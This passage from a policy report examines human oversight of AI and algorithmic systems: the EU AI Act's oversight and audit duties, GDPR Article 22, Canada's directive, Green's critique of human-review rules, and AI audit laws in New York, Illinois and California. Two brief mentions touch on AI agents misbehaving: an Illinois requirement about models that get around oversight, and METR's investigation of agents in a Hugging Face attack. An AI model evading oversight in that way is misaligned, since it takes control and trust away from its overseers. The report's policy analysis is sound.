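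The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI, so anything else that changed over the winter could have lowered the rate. Critics pointed to the workload, because the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and tired or hurried doctors find less. Some also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill within three months. The examinations with AI give these objections some support. Such tools usually raise the detection rate, yet the rate with AI was lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but a change in patients or workload would also produce it.

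Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for factors including the patients' age and sex, but only a randomised trial could settle the matter. Researchers would randomly assign some doctors to use the tool for months and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform on examinations without AI.

The rate may have fallen because doctors had forgotten what adenomas look like, or because they had grown used to waiting for the tool's marks and searched less actively when none appeared. The study cannot distinguish these explanations. Doctors who had forgotten would need retraining, whereas a habit of waiting might fade after a few weeks without the tool.

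The most obvious precaution is to have people regularly work without the system. The doctors in this study already did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. If the fall was a loss of skill, that much unaided work did not prevent it. None of the comparisons tested whether feedback would have helped, for example from a colleague who reviewed the recordings and showed the doctors which growths they had missed.

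## Laws that require human review, and the objection that they mislead

The Polish centres decided for themselves how their doctors would work with the colonoscopy tool. From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will require a hospital that adopts a new tool of this kind to assign trained people to oversee it. Other laws already call for human involvement in automated decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules give a false sense of security, because people cannot do the reviewing that legislators expect.

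### The AI Act's duties

Most of the Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

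Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, the accuracy to expect, known circumstances that create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Most of this information helps a reviewer choose which cases to check. The instructions need to cover explanations of the output only "where applicable", and providers have no general duty to show evidence with each output.

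According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the article does not specify how oversight of an agent should differ from oversight of a scoring tool.

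The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They can otherwise organise the oversight as they choose. The article does not require a set number of training hours or a test for overseers.

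Together, the two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. The override and the stop button give the overseer causal power, and the rules on understanding and interpretation help provide epistemic access. The required support could include enough rest and time. Neither article addresses the overseer's motives, so a recruiter who puts the employer's interests before an applicant's could satisfy every requirement. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is also weak, since wrong advice misled the doctors in Lahore despite their training.

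The most concrete rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each of them rejects 60% of wrong matches and 5% of right ones, like the original reviewer in the worked example. If their mistakes are independent, only 16% of wrong matches get past both, compared with 40% for one reviewer. Together they also reject almost 10% of right matches instead of 5%, but that is a sensible trade when a wrong match can lead to an arrest. The second reviewer adds little if the same resemblance misleads both.

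EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can do great harm. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Under a separate rule in Article 26, police who search recorded material still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

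### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which was published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26 but postpones the date they apply, which was originally 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses. Lawmakers moved the date because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready.

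| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

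The exemption in the third row could matter for years. A provider that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers after the deadline without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. Providers that regularly rebuild their systems will lose the exemption sooner.

The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit some duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. The Omnibus removes machinery from the main regime altogether, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules instead.

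Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems and has been in force since February 2025. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They now have to "take measures to support the development" of literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on smaller companies.

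Weakening Article 4 probably does little harm to oversight, because there is hardly any evidence that general courses help people catch errors. Article 26 still contains the duty to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary training. Until that duty applies, though, the weakened Article 4 is the Act's only general rule on training.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Where an exception permits such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene afterwards. The article has no rules on what the human should see, know or have learned.

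The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a bank that has an employee sign every refusal could claim that a person made the decision. European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidance from 2018, which requires the human involvement to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

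The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay, and lenders use it to decide on applications. An applicant refused by a lender wanted to know more about the score. On a narrow reading, Article 22 would have covered neither company, because SCHUFA had only produced a number and the lender could say that its own staff had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

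After this ruling, a score can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs off on the decision. It depends on how much the score influences the result, but the ruling does not give a threshold. The most convenient measure, how often staff depart from the score, is a poor one. Green notes that several guidance documents treat a decision as automated if the human agrees with the system too often. This gives organisations a reason to want disagreement for its own sake. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 yes/no decisions wrong and staff overrule it 100 times to show their independence. Even if they catch all 20 errors, they also reverse 80 correct decisions, leaving four times as many errors as before.

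### Canada's scale of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to first complete an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to how much its decisions could affect people. In the 2021 version, which Green surveyed, decisions at the two lower levels could go ahead without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, the process had to include specific points for human intervention, and a human had to make the final decision.

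Training requirements also rose with the level. The second level required documentation on the system's design and workings, the third required staff to complete courses, and the fourth required recurring courses and a way to verify that staff had taken them.

| Subject | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | Canadian directive (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for the reviewer | Instructions with accuracy, risks and help in interpreting outputs | None in the article | Documentation from the second level |
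| Systems covered | High-risk ones, for the oversight duties | Those that decide alone with significant effects on a person | Federal decision systems, on four levels |
| Choice of person | Competence, training, authority and support | Authority and competence, through guidance | A human decides at the two highest levels |
| Training | Necessary training, with no set content or length | None in the article | Courses at the third level, recurring ones at the fourth |

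Of the three, only Canada's links the amount of training to a defined scale. The scale measures how much harm a wrong decision could do, which is a good reason to want review, but not whether a person can improve on the system's decisions. A benefits tool could be at the highest level because the stakes are high, yet be so accurate that requiring a human to decide makes results worse. None of the oversight provisions in the table requires anyone to show that the reviewers reduce errors.

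### Green's argument

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world that regulate or give guidance on human oversight of government algorithms. He sorted them by the principle each emphasises.

| Approach | Documents | Kind of document | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Passed or proposed laws | GDPR Article 22 |
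| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | One law, three guidance documents, ten on American risk assessment tools | Canada's directive |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Two passed or proposed laws, five guidance documents | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The third group includes the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. None of the documents in this group precisely defines "meaningful", but Green finds three recurring elements: reviewers can disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the system's advice.

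The numbers do not show how common each approach is worldwide, because Green found the documents through searches, academic papers and news stories. He also deliberately included two controversial kinds of American tool, one that scores criminal defendants and one that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The survey is better evidence of what policymakers expect reviewers to do.

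He argues that people cannot reliably perform the review that these policies prescribe. He also argues that the policies still make flawed systems look acceptable, and shift the blame for harm from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. He concludes that before agencies use an algorithm, they should have to justify it, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval.

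Green defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction or decision. His objection therefore concerns reviewers, and he wants institutions to do more to oversee whole systems.

### Whether people can do the review

Green objects to the first approach because most government algorithms in courts and child welfare already advise a person who makes the decision, so a ban on solely automated decisions does not affect them. A right to human intervention afterwards helps only people who know about it, and only after the harm is done.

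The other two approaches depend on how well people use their discretion. In several American jurisdictions, judges have often overruled a risk assessment tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which has raised detention rates. They have also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. On understanding the system, Green relies partly on the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and by Bansal and their colleagues, in which transparency and explanations did not help people catch mistakes. He adds that people give more weight to whatever the algorithm measures. In simulated decisions on bail and sentencing, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and lay people to weigh risk more heavily relative to other considerations.

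The evidence from judges is not clear-cut. A judge who detains someone with a low score may be making a mistake, or may know something the tool does not measure. It is also hard to compare judges' decisions with the tool's, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The racial difference at equal scores is harder to excuse, though it could also partly reflect facts missing from the score.

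Green also cites a counterexample, an evaluation of the Allegheny tool that found staff had been able to override many of its errors. Sterz and colleagues mention other operators who spotted a system's mistakes, and conclude that results on human oversight are mixed. The studies of text extraction, bird images and well-designed practice in earlier sections support this conclusion.

Sterz and colleagues describe a method, conformal prediction, that restricts the human's choices. The system offers a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone. If it has several, a person chooses among them. In certain tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people with a free choice.

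With a 95% guarantee, the set would omit the right answer in up to about 50 of 1,000 cases on average, and the person could not correct those errors. The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the ones used to set it. The method also conflicts with Article 14, which requires that a person be able to override the system freely, because the person may choose only from the system's list. If the decisions significantly affect people, a system that decides the clear cases without a person would fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, while Canada's directive would forbid it at the two highest levels.

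Sterz and colleagues mainly reply that oversight is effective when the four conditions hold, so a law should secure those conditions. This helps designers, who can check for a working override or a manageable workload, but it does not fully answer Green. Whether a reviewer's knowledge is "sufficient" depends on how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones, which someone has to measure. Without that measurement, one could excuse any failure by supposing that the reviewer knew too little.

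The EDPS's practical measures, such as confidence scores and explainable decisions, have the same weakness, since each helps in some experiments but not in others. The appeals, liability and second opinions that Laux proposes would reduce the harm from failures, but they would not show that the first reviewer improves decisions.

Green also overgeneralizes when he claims that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one. The claim is plausible for the risk scores he mainly discusses, such as predictions of whether a defendant will commit another crime, because no one can look up the answer. It is false for a database entry that a clerk can compare with a CV, or a mathematical proof that software can check. But Green is writing about government decisions about individual people, where outputs can rarely be checked this way, so he is right to expect review to fail unless someone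 shows otherwise.

### Whether review makes flawed systems acceptable

*State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016) is Green's best example for the second premise. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in COMPAS but allowed courts to use it as long as judges exercised discretion and received a list of concerns about it. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

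Green sees a contradiction here. Courts have no reason to use the score if it may only accompany decisions that judges would have made anyway, but to improve sentences it has to change some of them. Having a human judge let the court approve the tool without settling whether it was good enough. A defender of the ruling could answer that a score might prompt a judge to reread the file, and that the rereading, not the score, changes the sentence. But the court would have to show that this happens, and research on automation bias gives reasons to doubt it.

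Green's example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man after a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers for following an improper process. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had said that the system, used alone, was wrong 96% of the time, and the department had chosen to use it in a city with a large Black population even though the technology was known to perform worse on Black faces. The officers did make a mistake, since the match was clearly wrong, but the people who bought the system had made the larger decision and faced less of the blame.

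How open a law is to this objection depends on how it uses human review. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article, so an organisation has a legal reason to add a person whether or not that person helps. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed this route but did not close it. The AI Act is less open to the objection because human oversight under Article 14 deals in particular with risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. The provider and deployer still have their own duties if the reviewer makes a mistake. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that AI governance practitioners also say oversight is not meant to be a catchall.

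Sterz and colleagues also provide an argument against scapegoating, since they hold that a reviewer without real power or knowledge is not morally responsible for the outcome. An officer with no way of knowing how often the system fails could use that argument, but it would not have helped the officers in Detroit much if the error rate was common knowledge in their department.

Green also infers, mainly from how officials defend their systems, that having a human reviewer reassures the public more than the review deserves. Allegheny County stressed that its tool did not "dictate" decisions. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns. Green also cites research in which people regarded decisions by algorithms as less fair and trustworthy than decisions by humans. If people see algorithms this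 way, mentioning a reviewer could raise trust even when the reviewer changes nothing.

These sources show that officials expected human review to reassure people, but they don't show that it did. Several American cities have banned police facial recognition even though officers review the matches, so review does not always reassure people. An experiment could test this by describing the same system to different groups, with and without a reviewer, and telling some of them how many errors the reviewer removes. If people trusted the reviewed system more, even after learning that review removed no errors, that would support Green.

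Green raises another objection, which better review could not answer. Some critics oppose predictive policing or facial recognition because of what these tools are for, and regard a more accurate version as worse. On their view, an excellent reviewer would only make an unjust system harder to criticise. Whether they are right depends on a moral judgment about each use, which evidence on hit rates cannot settle. The objection does support Green's view that an agency should ask whether to use a system at all before it asks who will review it.

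### Evidence and approval before adoption

Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, an agency justifies its use of an algorithm in writing. The agency must show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as the ban on facial recognition that many organisations want. It then considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and, using rigorous and transparent tests, how trustworthy the algorithm is.

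| Algorithm | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy | Mainly the algorithm, since too much human involvement can lower quality | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must test the combination before using it. Green suggests testing lay people first, because they are cheap to recruit and can reveal obvious problems, and then the officials who would do the job. After adoption, the agency keeps monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the system more often for one racial group than another.

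In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments that want to use surveillance technology to publish a report on its purpose and effects, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes its proposal and must respond to comments.

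The first stage follows even from a weaker version of his premise. If review helps in some settings and harms in others, and nobody can tell which from the design alone, an agency needs a test. The experiments described earlier in this report also suggest some changes to the plan. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than beginners, so a test on lay people could reject a system that experts would oversee well. The test must also include plenty of correct outputs, because how often overseers wrongly flag these matters as much as how often they catch errors.

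Such a test needs to be fairly large. Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases, and the officials who review it reject 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. In a yes/no task, they would reduce the errors per 1,000 cases from 100 to 85. If the agency tests them on 100 wrong outputs and 400 right ones, the margin of error is about 21 errors per 1,000 cases, so the test could not rule out that review adds errors. With 400 wrong outputs and 1,600 right ones, the margin falls to about 11, which is small enough to detect the reduction of 15. The larger test would take 40 officials judging 50 cases each, and somewhat more in practice because one official's judgments tend to resemble each other. This is affordable for a national benefits system, but a small town would need to share the cost with others or rely on tests done elsewhere.

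A good test result also does not hold indefinitely. Green points out that judges' use of risk assessments has changed over time, and officials who are attentive in a two-hour test may stop checking after a year. Approval would need to expire, or to require the agency to keep planting known errors and report how many its reviewers catch.

By default, Green would leave decisions to people until the evidence is available, except where a trustworthy algorithm handles a decision that needs little discretion. But he acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, so a two-year delay could mean two more years of worse decisions by unaided staff. An agency could reduce this harm by running the system in the background during the test, so that officials decide as before while the agency collects the data it needs for a comparison.

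Public approval serves a different purpose from testing. A city council can decide whether residents accept a form of surveillance, but it needs expert help to judge a hit rate. The second stage also has no obvious counterpart for private companies. Banks and employers do not hold public votes on systems such as credit models, so their evidence would have to go to a regulator or an auditor.

Much of the first stage could happen under the AI Act without an amendment. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. The European Commission already had to issue guidelines on applying that article, and in the Omnibus the European Parliament and Council extended this task to Article 26. In the guidelines, the Commission could define effective oversight as a measured reduction in errors or harm, and ask providers to test it with people like the intended overseers. Deployers would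 then receive the participants' hit and false alarm rates along with the system's accuracy, and could repeat the test with their own staff.

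## Audit requirements and what they have produced

Private companies face no public vote like the one Green wants for government algorithms, so some legislators want auditors to examine their AI systems. In an audit, an examiner who is independent of the system or organisation uses evidence to judge whether it meets stated criteria, then reports a conclusion.

Many examinations lack one of these parts. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had evidence, outside examiners and a published report, but no standard that OpenAI had to meet, so it could establish what the agents did but not whether OpenAI had complied with any rule. A developer that tests its own model against a published standard has criteria and evidence but no independent examiner.

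### Human review on paper and in practice

A control is a measure meant to prevent or catch a failure, and many AI policies name human review as one. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, auditors separately assess a control's design, its implementation and how well it operates. In the hospital case, the control could be a rule that a radiologist reviews every finding of the AI tool.

| What the auditor examines | Question | Evidence | A failure it could expose |
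|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Would the rule catch wrong findings if everyone followed it? | The policy, the screen the radiologist sees | The screen shows the tool's verdict without the scan |
| Implementation | Has the hospital put the rule into practice? | Software settings, rotas, training records | The software has no override, or nobody reviews at night |
| Operation | Did the review work throughout the year? | A sample of cases, override records, planted errors | Radiologists approve findings without looking |

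A policy can truthfully say that humans review a system's outputs without specifying who reviews them, what they see or how much time they have. The Mondaq commentary compares two reviewers who have the same authority on paper. One has time to disagree, while the other is allowed to reject any output but must clear several hundred by the end of the day.

Records of approval are easy to audit but prove little. Suppose an auditor draws 60 findings at random and sees a radiologist's approval on each. If radiologists had skipped 5% of findings, a sample with no missing approvals would occur less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly sure that they approved nearly all of them. But the approvals don't show whether the radiologists caught any errors. Duolingo found that even proctors with good internal accuracy scores upheld fake alerts. None of the American laws described below requires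 an auditor to measure reviewers' hit rate or false alarm rate.

### What the laws require

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring and promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law covers the algorithms these companies use to recommend and remove content, though it is not specifically an AI law. The AI Act relies on conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market.

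Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It requires independent audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for such developers, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

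California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. AB 1405 sets up a public register and bans unregistered auditors from checking AI controls that state law requires (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

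| Law | Who audits | What they may inspect | What qualifies them | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, in force since July 2023 | An auditor the employer hires | Left open, though the audit uses selection or scoring data | No financial stake in the employer or the result | Yearly | The public, as a summary on the employer's website |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37, in force | An organisation the platform hires | All relevant data and premises | Independence, technical competence, expertise in managing risk | At least yearly | EU and national regulators, and the public without confidential parts |
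| AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider itself for most sensitive uses, an approved outside body for many products | Outside body: documents, datasets and, if necessary, the model | Outside body: government approval of its independence and competence | Before sale and after substantial changes | Authorities on request |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | A third party the developer hires | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Demonstrated competence, access to experts in frontier model safety, no financial interest | Yearly | The state and the public, with redactions |
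| California AB 1405, from January 2029 | Registered auditors only | Left open | Registration, independence, a team with the necessary skills | Left open | The audited company |
| California SB 813, criteria due by January 2028 | A recognised organisation, if a company wants one | Left open | Expertise and independence, under criteria still to come | Left open | Left open |

The AI Act often requires less than an audit. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own system, without an outside examiner. A provider of biometric identification may do the same if it has followed the EU's technical standards; otherwise, an approved outside body must assess the system. Medical devices usually need outside assessment too, because older product rules already require it.

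Illinois requires an outside auditor but lets the developer write most of the criteria. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it handles models that get around oversight when its own staff use them. The Act doesn't set the threshold for danger. A developer that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it could pass, although the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and the public can criticise the framework.

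The Illinois auditor may see unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The Act does not mention testing the model. An auditor could argue that testing is reasonably necessary, but a developer could reply that the audit concerns compliance with its framework, which the auditor can judge from documents.

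Both California laws let the auditor and the client decide how much access the auditor gets. AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access, so a reader can tell whether the auditor queried the model or only read about it. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so its reader is the client. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and the state also receives the redacted copy. Penalties under the Illinois Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a first violation would cost at most 0.2% of that.

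Auditors also depend on the records companies keep. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. But companies may delete the logs after six months, so an outside auditor who comes once a year could find half of the year's logs missing. California's registered auditors will have to keep their own evidence for ten years.

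### Voluntary auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could break its commitment to use an external auditor without breaking the law.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised the same month could learn more than an Illinois auditor if they are allowed to watch training as it happens. To count as auditors, they would also need criteria to judge against and the freedom to report an unfavourable conclusion. A company can restrict both what an invited examiner asks and what it publishes, as OpenAI did with METR.

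### New York's experience

Local Law 144 has the longest record of any audit requirement aimed at AI. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job seeker would in late 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The study recorded 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices meant to tell applicants about automated hiring tools. Fourteen of the reports came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

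The other employers may still have complied with the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can use the same software and only one will need an audit, because the other says its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers itself exempt or is hiding the result.

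Human review therefore gives employers a way to avoid the audit, much as it can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. An employer may not know whether it qualifies. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some people who considered the AI's recommendations unimportant were still vulnerable to the bias in them. To find out, an employer would have to measure how much its recruiters rely on a score, which the law does not require.

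The published audits reported 386 impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects different groups. Only nine were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

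Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad audit result. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes an unfavourable audit in good faith. Wright and colleagues caution that their data cannot prove selective publication, but the data are consistent with it.

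A later study found more audits but similar problems. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covered every audit that could be found up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had one. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers also replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so people can check whether a tool has become fairer only if they saved the earlier report.

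In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls went to the wrong place. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, the city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, had received two complaints in two years. The same post states that the department found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17.

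The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. An applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software screened the application, so a law that relies on complaints is least effective against the employers that disclose least. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

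The Digital Services Act avoids one of these problems because the European Commission designates the platforms it covers, so everyone knows which companies must produce a report and can see a breach when one is missing. The auditor must give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to explain in writing what it will change, or why it will not follow the auditor's recommendations. Several of the first reports, published in late 2024, contained negative opinions. Employers in New York could avoid publishing unfavorable audit results by declaring their tools exempt.

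### What an impact ratio measures

Local Law 144 audits focus on a single calculation, the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, a tool screens 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum, so no tool can fail the audit.

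If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

The ratio can reveal a consistent preference for one group that a recruiter reviewing one application at a time would probably miss. The "generic" systems that Gaudeul and colleagues trained strongly favoured men, which an impact ratio would have shown. But the ratio measures only whether groups fare equally, so a tool that selected applicants at random, regardless of merit, would have a ratio close to 1. It is also unreliable in small samples. With 100 men and 100 women, a tool that gave every applicant the same 45% chance of selection would still produce a gap of ten or more selections between the groups about one time in six.

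The table uses invented numbers to show four other failures that a respectable ratio can hide.

| Failure | Example | Ratio in the audit | Ratio on closer inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite biases in two jobs | One job takes 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the other takes 20 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women | 1.00 | 0.40 in each job |
| Bias among the highest scores | 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, but the employer interviews the top 50, of whom 40 are men | 1.00 | 0.25 for an interview |
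| Applicants who do not state their sex | 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, and among those who left the question blank, 10 of 20 men and none of 20 women | 0.84 | 0.70 with everyone counted |
| A penalty for career breaks | The tool accepts 60% of applicants without a break and 10% of those with one, and 25% of women and 5% of men have had a break | 0.83 | 0.17 for people with a break |

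The first failure can occur because the city's guidance allows auditors to pool data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the official example seems to merge all the data a vendor has collected, which obscures differences between positions and even employers. The second follows from the rule for scoring tools, since few employers interview half of their applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could have violated the 0.8 rule once they accounted for missing demographic data.

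In the earlier example, the recruitment model's hidden reason for rejecting applicants was a career break. Women are more likely to have taken one, so the penalty lowers their ratio, but not below 0.8. An auditor who did only what the law requires would find nothing wrong, even though the tool rejects almost everyone who took time off. To find the penalty, the auditor would have to compare the same CVs with and without the break, which the law does not require.

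The ratio covers sex and race but not disability, age or pregnancy. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audits that Wright and colleagues read left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. The ratio also doesn't measure how people use the tool. A recruiter may correct the tool's bias, copy it or add a different one without changing the published number.

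### Arguments over compulsory audits

A company that volunteers for an audit can choose the questions, limit the auditor's access and edit the report. A law can take those choices away and require publication even when the results are embarrassing. Supporters of mandatory audits also compare them to financial audits. At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argued that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", Citizen Portal reports.

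At the same hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the bill premature. It argued that AI auditing has no objective standards or professional frameworks, so a register would promote audits of uneven quality. This objection weakens the comparison with finance, where accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue. AI auditors have no equivalent definition of a safe model or an adequate human reviewer. The final version of AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist.

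*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that New York's rules leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But audits done under those rules have also shown what a better rule would contain. Eticas, an auditing firm, studied existing audits and built software to automate them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of Eticas describe problems with the required data and metrics so that other legislators can avoid them. Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in more of them, but Gerchick and colleagues independently found similar problems. Waiting for standards before requiring audits would therefore delay such lessons. Illinois developers will have to hire auditors from the month California's criteria for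 verification organisations are due, a year before California's register has to exist.

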